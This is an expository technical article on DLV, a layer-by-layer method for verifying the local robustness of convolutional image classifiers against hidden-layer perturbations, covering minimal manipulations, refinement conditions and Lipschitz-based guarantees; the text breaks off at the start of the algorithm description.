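# Layer-by-layer verification of hidden-layer feature perturbations in deep convolutional networks

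## Convolutional networks, hidden activations and local robustness

Layer-by-layer verification checks whether small changes inside an image classifier can alter its answer. The classifier is a deep neural network, a chain of simple numerical operations called layers that turns a picture into a class label such as "stop sign". Most checks of such a network test whether altering the picture changes the label. A layer-by-layer check also alters the numbers at one hidden layer after another. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presents a framework based on this idea and a tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), that searches a region around the values one picture produces at a layer. Other verifiers pass a whole set of pictures through the layers at once.

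### From pixels to class scores

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel and 150,528 in all. Each layer is a function that turns one list into another, often of a different length. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the whole network as a composition of these functions,

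f = fₙ ∘ fₙ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ f₁,

where a typical layer computes fᵢ(z) = σᵢ(Wᵢz + bᵢ). It multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and then applies a simple nonlinear function σ. Training fixes the weights and biases. From then on the network is an ordinary function, and one can try to prove things about it.

The early layers of a convolutional network are convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them, sums the products and adds a bias to get one number. A filter that responds to edges at some angle produces a map of where those edges lie, and a layer with 32 filters produces 32 maps. The layer is still multiplying its input by a matrix, but most of the matrix's entries are zero and many of the others repeat. Stanford's CS231n course notes,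 *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, give the width of each map as (W − F + 2P)/S + 1, where W is the width of the input, F the width of the filter, P the number of zeros added at each edge and S the step by which the filter moves.

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), usually follows the convolution. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Max-pooling then shrinks the feature maps, most commonly by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Both operations discard information (ReLU turns both −3 and −5 into 0), so different images can produce identical activations in later layers.

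The layers towards the end of the network are fully connected, meaning each unit takes every output of the previous layer as input. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The activation of a layer for a given image is the vector of values that the layer's units, or neurons, take. Each unit supplies one dimension of the vector, and the activation at layer 0 is the image itself. Hidden layers are those between the input and the output, and the early ones are large. Huang and colleagues count 21,632 dimensions in the first hidden layer of DLV's MNIST network, almost 28 times as many as in the image. They trained the network with an example script for the Keras programming library. The later version of that script in *Example CNN ConvNet* starts with 32 filters of 3 × 3, which is consistent with their count. By the formula above,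 a 28 × 28 image without padding gives 26 × 26 maps, and 26 × 26 × 32 = 21,632.

VGG16, a much larger network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, shows how the sizes change with depth. The dimensions below follow from the layer shapes listed in CS231n.

| Stage of VGG16 | Shape | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First and second convolutions, each | 224 × 224 × 64 | 3,211,264 |
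| After the first pooling | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| After the last pooling | 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Huang and colleagues report 3,211,264 dimensions for what they call the second layer of VGG16. The "16" in the name covers only convolutional and fully connected layers, but in DLV they also count ReLU, pooling, zero-padding and dropout steps (dropout switches units off at random during training). By their count, the MNIST network has 12 layers, two of them convolutional. In VGG16, the first convolution, the ReLU after it and the second convolution all have outputs of 3,211,264 dimensions, so the reported size does not identify which of them is "layer 2".

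### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Verification compares ordinary software with its specification. An image classifier has no specification in the usual sense, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a car. We can still require consistency. If the network classifies a picture correctly, it should give the same answer for a copy that a person can barely tell from the original.

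Networks often lack local robustness. DLV altered an image that a network for German traffic signs had classified as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0, until the network classified it as a 30-mile speed limit with a confidence of 0.79. Such an image is called an adversarial example, though the definition doesn't require an attacker. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples relative to an input x that the network and a human judge classify the same way. An adversarial example is a second input x̂, within a distance d of x, that the human still puts in the same class but the network does not.

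Distance here usually means one of three norms. Suppose two pixels change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4. The L1 norm is the sum of the changes (0.7), the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance (0.5), and the L∞ norm is the largest change (0.4).

Humans cannot judge every image near a given input, so verifiers use distance as a proxy for human judgement. The field's central property, local robustness, is therefore defined by distance. A network is locally robust at an input x within radius d if it assigns the same class to x and to every input x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ d. The property is local because it concerns a single image, so a proof for one photograph of a car does not carry over to any other photograph. It also does not imply that the class is correct, since the network may assign the same wrong class to every input within the radius.

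### Testing, verification and the meaning of a verdict

If each pixel of an MNIST image can change by at most one grey level out of 256, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ candidate images (each pixel goes down one level, stays the same or goes up one level), a number with 375 digits. Testing runs the network on some of these images. A single image that changes the class proves that the network is not robust to these changes, and anybody can confirm the result by running the network on that image. Even a million images that keep the class don't rule out a failure among the rest. Attack algorithms select candidates strategically and find failures far faster than random trials would, but a failure may still exist when an attack finds none.

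Verification aims to rule out failures across the entire region. It must guarantee the result, either by reasoning about all the inputs together or by showing that its search cannot miss a failure. Huang and colleagues note in their 2018 survey that even simple constraints on inputs and outputs can make the problem NP-hard. In practice, this means that the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows extremely fast as networks get larger.

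Verifiers have three possible verdicts: the property holds, it is violated, or the result is unknown. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, still uses these verdicts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an example problem consisting of one MNIST image, one robustness radius and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and nothing for "unknown", and it lost 150 points for a wrong verdict. When tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to supply the offending input, and the organisers ran the network on it. A "holds" verdict has no comparably quick check, so trust in it depends heavily on the reasoning the verifier used.

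Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and the property is violated whenever it returns "violated". Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they overestimate the set of outputs that the network can produce. If the whole estimated set stays inside the correct class, the network is robust. If part of the set falls in another class, the network may still be robust, because it may never produce those outputs.

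Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in different ways, and the difference matters for DLV. The paper that introduced DLV describes the method as sound, and as complete if the steps of the search are "minimal", meaning so fine that any class change along a step shows at one of its two end points. This usage treats DLV as a search for misclassifications. Any misclassification it finds at a layer is a real class change at that layer, and if the steps are minimal, it misses none. Liu and colleagues describe DLV as always complete, and as sound if the steps are minimal. The two descriptions agree in substance but swap the words. Under both, the verdict "safe", which a user would want to rely on, requires minimal steps. Liu and colleagues' usage has the advantage that "sound" applies directly to that verdict.

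Some authors also require a proof to hold for the rounded arithmetic that computers use, because a proof about exact real arithmetic can fail there. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team behind PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, claims this property, "floating-point soundness", for its tool.

### Perturbing a hidden layer

A network can be split after layer k into F, the layers up to and including k, and G, the layers after it. For an image x, the activation at layer k is F(x) and the class scores are G(F(x)). Perturbing the hidden layer means replacing F(x) with a nearby vector a, running only G on it, and comparing the resulting class with the original one.

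Perturbing a hidden activation directly differs from perturbing the input image. In the second case, one picks a nearby image x′ and computes its activation F(x′) at layer k, so the result is always an activation that some image produces. An activation perturbed directly may not come from any image, because images of 784 pixels can produce only a very small part of the space of vectors of 21,632 numbers.

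Huang and colleagues define a network as safe for an input x and a region around its activation at layer k if every activation in that region leads to the same class as x at the output layer. At layer 0, with all inputs within distance d of x as the region, this is exactly local robustness.

In practice, DLV classifies a changed activation by using a solver to search for an input that produces it, then running the whole network on that input. If the solver finds no such input, DLV discards the activation. When such an input exists, the result is the same as running only the remaining layers on the changed activation.

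They analyse hidden layers because of the widely held view that successive layers compute representations that are less and less sensitive to irrelevant variation, until a linear rule can separate the classes. They also assume that the region at each layer contains only activations that a human observer would consider close enough to belong in the same class. This is reasonable at layer 0, where a person can compare two pictures. At the first hidden layer, the person would have to compare activations made up of 21,632 numbers. Unless someone maps the activations back to pictures, a hidden region is based on a chosen radius rather than on human perception.

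### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to draw on paper makes the difference between the two kinds of perturbation concrete. It has a single input number x and one hidden layer with two units,

h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x).

This is an ordinary ReLU layer with weights 1 and −1 and no biases. For x = 0.2, the values before the ReLU are 0.2 and −0.2, so the activation is h = (0.2, 0). For x = −0.6, they are −0.6 and 0.6, so h = (0, 0.6). The network has no output layer yet, and one can add any rule that maps (h1, h2) to a class without changing the hidden layer.

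At most one of the two units is above zero at a time. As x falls from 0.2 to −0.6, the activation moves left along the horizontal axis to the origin and then up the vertical axis.

Starting from x = 0.2, an input perturbation of up to 0.3 lets x range from −0.1 to 0.5. The resulting activations form an L, made up of the horizontal axis from the origin to (0.5, 0) and the vertical axis from the origin to (0, 0.1). Perturbing each hidden unit by up to 0.3 instead gives a full square around (0.2, 0), with h1 between −0.1 and 0.5 and h2 between −0.3 and 0.3. The square contains the whole L, but it also contains points that no value of x produces. These include (0.2, 0.1), where both units are positive, and all the points with negative coordinates, which a ReLU never outputs.

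## Searching a region at a single layer

The square around (0.2, 0) in the two-unit network contains infinitely many activations, and a program can classify only finitely many, so DLV classifies the points of a grid. It needs a further condition on how fine the grid is to conclude anything about the activations between those points.

### Safety at layer k and the human observer

Let a₀ be the activation of the original image x at layer k, and let ηₖ be a region around it. Safety at layer k requires the network to assign every activation in ηₖ to the same class as x. Any network passes this test when ηₖ contains only a₀, so the significance of a pass depends on how the region is chosen. Huang and colleagues justify their choice by assuming that a human observer would put the whole region in one class.

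People don't see hidden layers, so the assumption needs interpreting there. One interpretation is that a hidden activation stands for the images that produce it, and the assumption holds if a person would put all of those images in the class of x. This can be partly tested by altering activations and mapping the results back to images. Huang and colleagues did this for the first layer of a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The changes were visible to a person, and the network misclassified some of the changed images. This doesn't refute the assumption, because a visible change need not alter what the picture shows, but it does show that a fixed radius at a hidden layer doesn't keep the images indistinguishable from the original. The interpretation also doesn't cover activations that no input produces, such as (0.2, 0.1), because there is no picture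 to judge.

Alternatively, the user can stipulate the region by deciding that the later layers should tolerate changes of a certain size. The check then tests whether they do. This view fits DLV's experiments better. Huang and colleagues let each selected unit move by up to 1 in either direction for handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet pictures, without adjusting that radius to what people can see.

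Their general reason for working at hidden layers does not justify this assumption. If deeper layers ignore irrelevant variation, then similar images have nearby activations, but the assumption requires that nearby activations come from similar images. A layer that discards information can also give dissimilar images nearby activations.

### Steps and the rectangles they span

DLV moves through ηₖ in discrete steps, which Huang and colleagues call manipulations. They intend these to model disturbances such as scratches, weather or a bad camera angle. The tool's manipulations are simpler. Each one adds −s, 0 or +s to every selected dimension, where s is a fixed span, and changes at least one of them. The region extends a whole number of spans to each side, so the steps reach its edges exactly.

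In the two-unit network, with the square of half-width 0.3 and s = 0.3, the eight possible manipulations from (0.2, 0) lead to the other eight points of a 3 × 3 grid.

Each manipulation also spans a rectangle, which contains every activation whose coordinates all lie between their values before and after the step. The step from (0.2, 0) to (0.5, 0.3) spans the upper right quarter of the square. The step to (0.5, 0) changes only one unit, so its rectangle is a line segment. A set of manipulations is *valid* if the starting activation lies in the interior of the union of their rectangles. In two dimensions, the four diagonal steps are enough. A set in which every step raises h1 is not valid, because it leaves everything to the left of the starting point unexplored.

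The rectangles link the finite search to the continuous region. DLV compares the classes at the two ends of a step and never samples the inside of the rectangle. This comparison is supposed to cover all the activations in the rectangle.

### Ladders and zero variation

A single step rarely reaches the whole region, so DLV chains steps together. A *ladder* is a sequence of activations that starts at a₀ and moves from each activation to the next by a valid manipulation. It never repeats an activation, and it ends where the next step would leave ηₖ. With one unit, a region of [−1, 1] around a₀ = 0 and a span of 0.5, the two ladders are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, −0.5, −1. With more units, the ladders branch because each step can use a different manipulation.

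Huang and colleagues require the set of ladders to be *complete* and *covering*. The set is complete if, for every activation a ladder reaches and every valid manipulation there, some ladder in the set follows the same route to that activation and then applies that manipulation. The ladders then form a tree rooted at a₀, with one branch per manipulation. (Taken literally, this definition includes the step straight back to the previous activation. It makes sense only without such steps, because a ladder may not repeat an activation.) The set is covering if the rectangles along its ladders together contain all of ηₖ.

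The network then assigns a class to each activation on each ladder. For two neighbours on a ladder, let diff be 1 if their classes differ and 0 if they agree. The variation of the region is

V = sup over all ladders of Σₜ diff(aₜ, aₜ₊₁),

the largest number of class changes along any one ladder. Huang and colleagues adapted it from the idea of bounded variation in analysis, which measures how far a function moves up and down in total. Only the case V = 0 matters for safety. Every ladder starts at a₀, so zero variation means that every activation on every ladder has the class of x. If V = 0 for a complete and covering set of ladders, the network is *safe with respect to manipulations*.

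### Two theorems and the condition between them

Theorem 1 of the DLV paper shows that the continuous property implies the finite one: if a network is safe at layer k, it is safe with respect to any set of manipulations. Every activation on a ladder lies in ηₖ, so if all of ηₖ leads to one class, no two neighbours on a ladder can differ in class, and the variation is zero. A class change on a ladder is therefore a real violation of safety at that layer.

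A "safe" verdict requires the converse, which Theorem 2 proves when the manipulations are *minimal*. A step from b to b′ is minimal if one cannot split it into two finer steps that meet at an activation whose class differs from those of both b and b′. A minimal step may still change the class between b and b′.

Suppose a network is safe with respect to minimal manipulations, but some activation a in ηₖ changes the class. The ladders cover the region, so a lies in the rectangle of some step from b to b′. Because the step is minimal, a class change inside its rectangle must also occur at b or b′. But b and b′ are both on a ladder, and zero variation means that both have the class of x, so a cannot exist.

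The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the condition that steps are minimal, and how much that condition assumes depends on which finer steps count. If any real-valued displacement counts, then calling a step minimal amounts to claiming that its rectangle contains no undetected class change, which is what the search set out to establish. If only multiples of the span s count, every single step is automatically minimal, but the theorem then covers only the grid, not the continuous region around it.

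Huang and colleagues write that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical", and that for a deep network it is generally intractable to decide whether a given set is minimal. They partly address this by making the steps finer from one layer to the next. A 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues lists layer-by-layer refinement among the methods that compute converging bounds, not among those with deterministic guarantees. This classification is fair because the search's "safe" verdict becomes reliable only as the steps shrink.

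### A class change between the grid points

When the steps are not minimal, the search can miss a class change, even with one hidden unit. Let the unit's value h range over [−1, 1], with an original value of 0 and a step of 1, so that the search visits −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the network assigns the original class everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6. All three grid points have the same class, both ladders have zero variation, and the network is safe with respect to these manipulations. But it is not safe at layer k, because h = 0.5 lies in the region and changes the class. The step from 0 to 1 is not minimal because one can split it at 0.5, where the class differs from the class at both ends.

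Huang and colleagues show the same thing in their paper. They trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 20 units, to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. It classified more than 99% of points correctly. They then searched a square with sides of length 2, centred on the input (3.59, 1.11), using a step of 1. The network gave all nine grid points the same class, although the curve runs through the square and the class changes inside it. The network therefore met the definition of safety with respect to these manipulations at the input layer. DLV detected a class change only after it moved to the first hidden layer and used finer steps there.

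The settings for images are as coarse in each dimension as those in the one-unit example. On MNIST, Huang and colleagues started at the first hidden layer, selected up to 150 of its units, and allowed each to change within [−1, 1] in steps of 1, so each selected unit takes three values. When they limited the search to 40 dimensional changes, DLV found no class change for some images and reported the network safe for them at every layer from the first onwards. This result establishes safety with respect to manipulations, and the search would have missed a class change at half a step.

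### The objection from continuous verification

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Reluplex*, soon after the first version of DLV appeared. They pointed out that a "safe" result from a discretised search depends on the assumption that the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. Their tool, Reluplex, writes the network's weighted sums and ReLUs as constraints on real numbers and looks for a solution that violates the property. If it proves that no such solution exists, the proof applies to every real-valued point, so there can be no "irregularities hiding between the discrete points".

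That guarantee could take hours to prove. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one of the 300-ReLU networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For one of their five test points, the proof for an L∞ radius of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. In a later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues doubted that a method that encodes the full network could handle networks of practical size, and reported that their MNIST network had 630,016 ReLU units.

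They also defended discretisation on the grounds that images consist of discrete pixels, usually with 256 levels per colour, so there is nothing between neighbouring levels for a search to miss. This is a good argument at the input layer, provided the search moves one level at a time. If pixels are scaled to the interval from 0 to 1, one level is a step of 1/255, and a step of 1 would go all the way from black to white.

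The answer is much weaker at a hidden layer, where activations are weighted sums of pixels and take real values. Finitely many images still produce only finitely many activations, but those activations do not sit on a grid with spacing 1. If a first-layer unit gives a pixel a weight of 0.5, changing that pixel by one grey level moves the unit's value by about 0.002 before the ReLU, and a hidden step of 1 is about 500 times as large.

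DLV also discards activations that no input produces, which makes the problem worse, as the two-unit network shows. Of the nine grid points in its square, only (0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0) come from any input. The others have a negative coordinate or two positive ones. If DLV discards those seven, it never checks the inputs just below zero, whose activations lie on the vertical axis between (0, 0) and (0, 0.1). Rectangles cover that segment, but each has an end point that DLV has discarded, and the argument for Theorem 2 needs a class at both ends. Running only the later layers on the seven points would give each of them a class.

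Huang and colleagues also objected that the benefit of Reluplex's ability to handle continuous spaces was not yet clear, because earlier work had argued that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. If the class scores were linear functions of the activation across a grid cell, checking the corners would be enough, because if the original class led at every corner, it would also lead everywhere inside. But a ReLU network is only piecewise linear. Its class scores can bend between two grid points, and a single bend is enough to allow the class change between 0.4 and 0.6.

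A search at a hidden layer can cover a continuous region instead of a grid. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Conv-Reluplex*, repeat the objection of Katz and colleagues and apply Reluplex to hidden activations. They run an image through the convolutional and pooling layers and let each value of the resulting activation vary continuously within a radius δ. Reluplex then checks the fully connected layers that follow. For one handwritten 6, it found no class change at δ = 0.2. At 0.3 it found an activation that the network classified as 5, and at 0.5 it found one classified as 8. The check covers all real values within each radius, so minimality is not an issue.

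### Closing the gap with a Lipschitz constant

A grid can also support a real proof if one knows how fast the network's scores can change. Let g(h) be the margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The class stays the same as long as g is positive. Suppose the margin has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance:

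|g(h) − g(h′)| ≤ L·|h − h′|.

In one dimension, if grid points are a distance s apart, every value h in the region is within s/2 of a grid point p. The margin at h is therefore at least g(p) − Ls/2. If every sampled margin exceeds Ls/2, every margin in the region is positive and the network is safe at that layer. DLV's grid check tests only whether the sampled margins are above zero.

Suppose L = 4. Each sampled margin must then exceed 2 when s = 1 and 0.2 when s = 0.1. Network A has the margin g(h) = 4|h − 0.5| − 0.4, which fits the earlier example because it is negative exactly between 0.4 and 0.6 and never changes faster than 4 per unit. For comparison, network B has the margin g(h) = 1 + 0.5h, which stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so its class never changes.

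| Spacing s | Grid points | Required margin | Smallest sampled margin, A | Smallest sampled margin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | above 2 | 1.6: undecided | 0.5: undecided |
| 0.1 | 21 | above 0.2 | −0.4: class change found | 0.5: safe |

At the coarse spacing, the plain grid check would have classified network A as safe, but the Lipschitz condition is inconclusive. The finer grid gives a conclusive result in both cases.

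An overestimate of L never produces a false proof, but it requires a finer grid than necessary. Network B's margin never changes by more than 0.5 per unit, so L = 0.5 would also have been a valid constant. The required margin at s = 1 would then have been 0.25, and three grid points would have been enough.

### Minimality from Lipschitz constants

Some of DLV's developers took this route in their next papers. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) search a grid of images whose pixels differ from the original by multiples of a step τ. They call a grid image a misclassification aggregator if it is misclassified whenever any image within a certain distance of it is. If every grid image has this property and none is misclassified, the whole region is safe. The property plays the same role as minimality in Theorem 2, but one can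 derive it from numbers. They propose shrinking τ until the search either finds an adversarial example or meets the condition for safety.

Their condition is τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is a Lipschitz constant for the network's confidence in the original class and ℓ is the smallest difference in that confidence between any two inputs of different classes. The first of its two problems is that, over all real-valued inputs, ℓ is zero for any continuous network that predicts more than one class, so no positive τ is small enough. This is because two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together, which makes their confidences arbitrarily close too. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but the resulting positive value provides no guarantee.

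The second problem is the distance. Their proof assumes that every image in the region lies within τ/2 of a grid image in the L1 norm. This is true with one pixel. With two, the centre of a grid cell differs from each corner by τ/2 in both pixels, which makes an L1 distance of τ. (The L∞ norm would give τ/2, and Wicker and colleagues do allow for other norms where the covering holds.)

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, put both right. They replace ℓ with the margin at each grid image, which one run of the network provides, and they replace τ/2 with half the diagonal D of a grid cell. For n pixel values, D is nτ in the L1 norm, √n·τ in the L2 norm and τ in the L∞ norm. Every class c has its own Lipschitz constant ħ_c. A grid image p with class c passes if

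g(p) ≥ (D/2) · max over c′ ≠ c of (ħ_c + ħ_c′).

The constants appear in pairs because the margin is the difference between two scores, and in the worst case the leading score falls while the other rises. Wu and colleagues impose the condition on every grid image in the region, but their proof requires it only for those that keep the original class, since a misclassified grid image already counts as a failure.

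Wu and colleagues want to find the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial example. If the nearest misclassified grid image is at distance r, and the condition holds, the maximum safe radius lies between r − D/2 and r. Halving τ halves the width of this interval.

The number of dimensions affects how hard the condition is to meet. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with τ = 0.1 and the L2 norm, half the diagonal is 0.1 × √784 / 2 = 1.4. Wu and colleagues measure scores as probabilities, so no margin can exceed 1, and the two Lipschitz constants can add up to at most 0.71, even where the network gives one class a probability of 1. With a step of one grey level, the limit rises to about 18. The L∞ norm makes the diagonal much shorter, but the constants are generally larger because every pixel can change at once within a small L∞ distance.

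Valid Lipschitz constants exist for all the usual layers, including convolution, ReLU, max-pooling and softmax. Multiplying them gives a valid constant for the whole network, but the product is usually far too large to be useful. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tight constants are hard to estimate. They therefore assume that some constant exists and choose the step size τ themselves, so the error bound applies only if τ is small enough. In the experiments of Wicker and colleagues, a manipulation sets a pixel to the top or bottom of its range. Steps of that size are good for finding misclassifications but cannot rule them out. Wicker and colleagues report that they detected many instabilities in state-of-the-art networks and had "not yet found a network that is safe".

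Both papers apply the argument only to input images, but it could also be used at a hidden layer, with Lipschitz constants for the layers that follow. The grid in DLV's MNIST settings would be far from meeting the condition. With 150 selected units and a step of 1, half the L2 diagonal of a cell is √150/2, or about 6.1, so the constants of the two competing classes would have to add up to no more than 0.16.

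## Moving the search from one layer to the next

When DLV finds no class change at a layer, it moves to the next layer instead of repeating the search with a finer grid. It builds a new region and set of manipulations from the previous ones, then searches again. Two conditions are supposed to link the layers, one on the regions and one on the manipulations.

### Reasons for working layer by layer

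Huang and colleagues present moving to the next layer as a partial remedy for not knowing whether the manipulations are minimal. If each layer's steps are at least as fine as the previous layer's, a class change that fell between two grid points at layer k−1 may fall on a grid point at layer k. In a discrete space, the refinement ends when the steps reach the smallest possible unit.

Hidden-layer values may also help in choosing which dimensions to change. DLV selects the units whose values are furthest from their layer's average, because its developers think that such values represent "more explicit" knowledge and that changing them is more likely to change the class. Choosing units by derivatives computed up to several layers ahead was less effective in their experiments. The distance-from-average rule can also be applied to pixels, so it is a reason to search hidden layers only if extreme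 hidden values are more informative about the class than extreme pixel values.

Their third reason is that the solver never has to handle the whole network at once. Earlier verifiers of this kind translated the network into a single set of constraints, and Huang and colleagues cite one from 2010 that worked with only six neurons. The blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), written soon after DLV appeared, said the layer-by-layer approach was apparently "the key innovation that makes the problem tractable" for a solver.

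For this reason, Huang and colleagues doubted in 2017 that Reluplex, which encodes the full network, could scale from the 300 ReLU nodes in its demonstration to the 630,016 they reported for their MNIST network.

The second number, 630,016, is probably a mistake. The paper reports 600,810 parameters for the MNIST network, which exactly matches two convolutional layers with 32 filters of 3 × 3, a 2 × 2 max-pooling layer, and fully connected layers of 128 and 10 units. A network with that layout has 21,632 + 18,432 + 128 = 40,192 ReLUs. Adding the 589,824 weights between the pooled maps and the 128 units gives 630,016, so the count seems to include weights as well as units. Still, 40,192 is about 134 times 300, so it was reasonable at the time to doubt that Reluplex could scale that far.

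But Reluplex covered every real-valued input in a region, while DLV covered only a grid over selected units. The comparison is also out of date for verifiers in general. Vanderbilt University's *NNV Design Studio* lists robustness verification of VGG16 and VGG19 among the features of NNV, a tool that computes whole sets of reachable values.

### The region condition

Let φₖ be the function that layer k computes, so that it turns an activation at layer k−1 into one at layer k. Definition 6 in the DLV paper also uses a mapping ψₖ in the opposite direction. It requires the region ηₖ to contain the activation of the original image x and, when mapped back, to cover the region at the previous layer:

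ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ).

Huang and colleagues suggest taking ψₖ as the inverse of φₖ. ReLU and max-pooling have no inverse in the ordinary sense, because different activations can give the same result. The condition still makes sense if ψₖ(ηₖ) is the preimage of ηₖ, meaning all the activations at layer k−1 that the layer sends into ηₖ. It is then equivalent to

φₖ(ηₖ₋₁) ⊆ ηₖ,

so every activation in the earlier region must land inside the later one. If this holds at every layer from 1 to k, then ηₖ is a covering region: it contains the activations of all the inputs in η₀.

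Safety at layer k now implies safety at layer k−1. For any activation a in ηₖ₋₁, the condition puts φₖ(a) in ηₖ. Because the network is safe at layer k, the remaining layers assign φₖ(a) the class of x. Running the network from a means computing φₖ(a) and then applying those same layers, so a is also assigned the class of x. Repeating the argument down to layer 0 gives local robustness on the input region η₀.

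Safety at layer 0 does not imply safety at layer 1, even when the region condition holds. The two-unit network with h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x) is a counterexample. Its inputs range from −0.1 to 0.5, and the hidden region is the square of half-width 0.3 around (0.2, 0). The region condition holds because the square contains the L-shaped set of activations that these inputs produce. The output layer keeps the original class as long as h2 is below 0.2. No input in the range gives an h2 above 0.1, so the network is safe at layer 0. It is not safe at layer 1, because the square also contains (0.2, 0.3), where the class changes.

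The region must therefore be large enough to satisfy the condition, but any excess can introduce class changes that the inputs never cause. DLV builds each new region as a box. For every unit it selected at layer k−1, it selects the unit of layer k that takes that unit as an input and whose value is furthest from the layer's average. It then widens the box until a solver confirms that the box covers the earlier region. The box can cover that region only if it also allows for changes in the units DLV did not select.

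### Refinement by layer

The region condition applies to continuous regions, but DLV searches only the activations that its manipulations reach. DLV therefore needs a second condition to connect the search in one layer to the search in the next.

A step from b to b′ at layer k−1 changes the activation at layer k from φₖ(b) to φₖ(b′). Under Definition 7, the step is *refinable* at layer k if some sequence of valid manipulations at that layer starts at φₖ(b) and ends exactly at φₖ(b′). The manipulations at layer k are a *refinement by layer* if every valid manipulation of every activation in ηₖ₋₁ is refinable.

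For example, suppose layer k−1 has a unit u and layer k has a unit v = 1.5u + 1. A step from u = 0 to u = 1 moves v from 1 to 2.5. Three steps of 0.5 at layer k reach 2.5, so a span of 0.5 refines this step. A span of 1 takes v from 1 to 2 and then to 3, skipping 2.5.

Theorem 3 states that if the manipulations at layer k are a refinement by layer, then safety with respect to manipulations at layer k implies safety with respect to manipulations at layer k−1. To see why, follow a ladder at layer k−1 from the activation of x to some activation b and replace each step with the matching sequence at layer k. Joined together, these sequences form a path from the activation of x at layer k to φₖ(b). If the path stays inside ηₖ, the ladders at layer k also reach φₖ(b), and zero variation means that it has the class of x. The class of b is the same as that of φₖ(b), so no ladder at layer k−1 can reach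 a class change. (Definition 7 doesn't require the path to stay inside ηₖ, but the formula that DLV gives its solver does.)

Exact refinement is hard to achieve with real weights. Suppose v also depends on a second unit, with a weight of 0.37. Changing one or both units by 1 can now change v by 1.5, 0.37, 1.87 or 1.13, and the largest span that divides all four numbers is 0.01. To cover changes of up to 1.87 in either direction, the search would have to try 375 values of v. In the previous layer, three values for each of the two units were enough. Trained weights have many more digits and units usually have many more inputs, so the common span can be far smaller.

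ReLU adds a further difficulty because it removes any part of a step that lies below zero, and the part that remains can have any length up to the full step. A step of 1 from −0.3 to 0.7 raises the output by 0.7, but the same-sized step from −0.31 to 0.69 raises it by 0.69. Over a continuous region that crosses zero, no fixed span can match every such change exactly. Theorem 3 still holds because its proof uses only the finitely many activations that ladders reach, although Definition 7 covers every activation in ηₖ₋₁.

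### The chain of implications

Huang and colleagues combine the two conditions with their single-layer theorems, aiming for a chain of implications that ends at "safe at layer 0", which means local robustness at the input.

| If the network is… | then it is… | provided that… |
|---|---|---|
| safe at layer k | safe at layer k−1 | the regions satisfy the region condition |
| safe at layer k | safe with respect to manipulations at layer k | (no condition) |
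| safe with respect to manipulations at layer k | safe at layer k | the manipulations at layer k are minimal |
| safe with respect to manipulations at layer k | safe with respect to manipulations at layer k−1 | the manipulations are a refinement by layer |

A search establishes only that the network is safe with respect to the manipulations at the layer it searched. If the manipulations at layer k are minimal, the network is safe at layer k, and the region condition extends this result to the input. Alternatively, refinement by layer can first extend the search result to layer 0, where minimal manipulations then establish local robustness. Both routes require minimal manipulations at some layer. Theorem 3 can't remove this requirement, because it only derives a result about one finite set of activations from a result about another.

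Minimality seems easiest to obtain at layer 0, where a search can move one grey level at a time. Such a search would complete the verification at layer 0, without searching the hidden layers. A hidden-layer search that refined it exactly would also have to visit the activations of all those images, so it would save work only where many images share an activation.

When DLV finds an activation at layer k that changes the class, it must still find an input in η₀ that produces that activation to show that the class can also change at layer 0.

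### From the starting layer to the verdict

Algorithm 1 puts the conditions to work. The user supplies a trained network, an image, a starting layer, the maximum number of dimensions to vary there, the span of a step and the number of spans on each side. According to the installation page by Xiaowei Huang, the first author of the DLV paper, these settings go into a configuration file before the program runs. Starting at the chosen layer, DLV repeats three steps:

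1. It determines the region ηₖ. At the starting layer, the region follows from the user's settings. At every later layer, ηₖ must satisfy the region condition with ηₖ₋₁.
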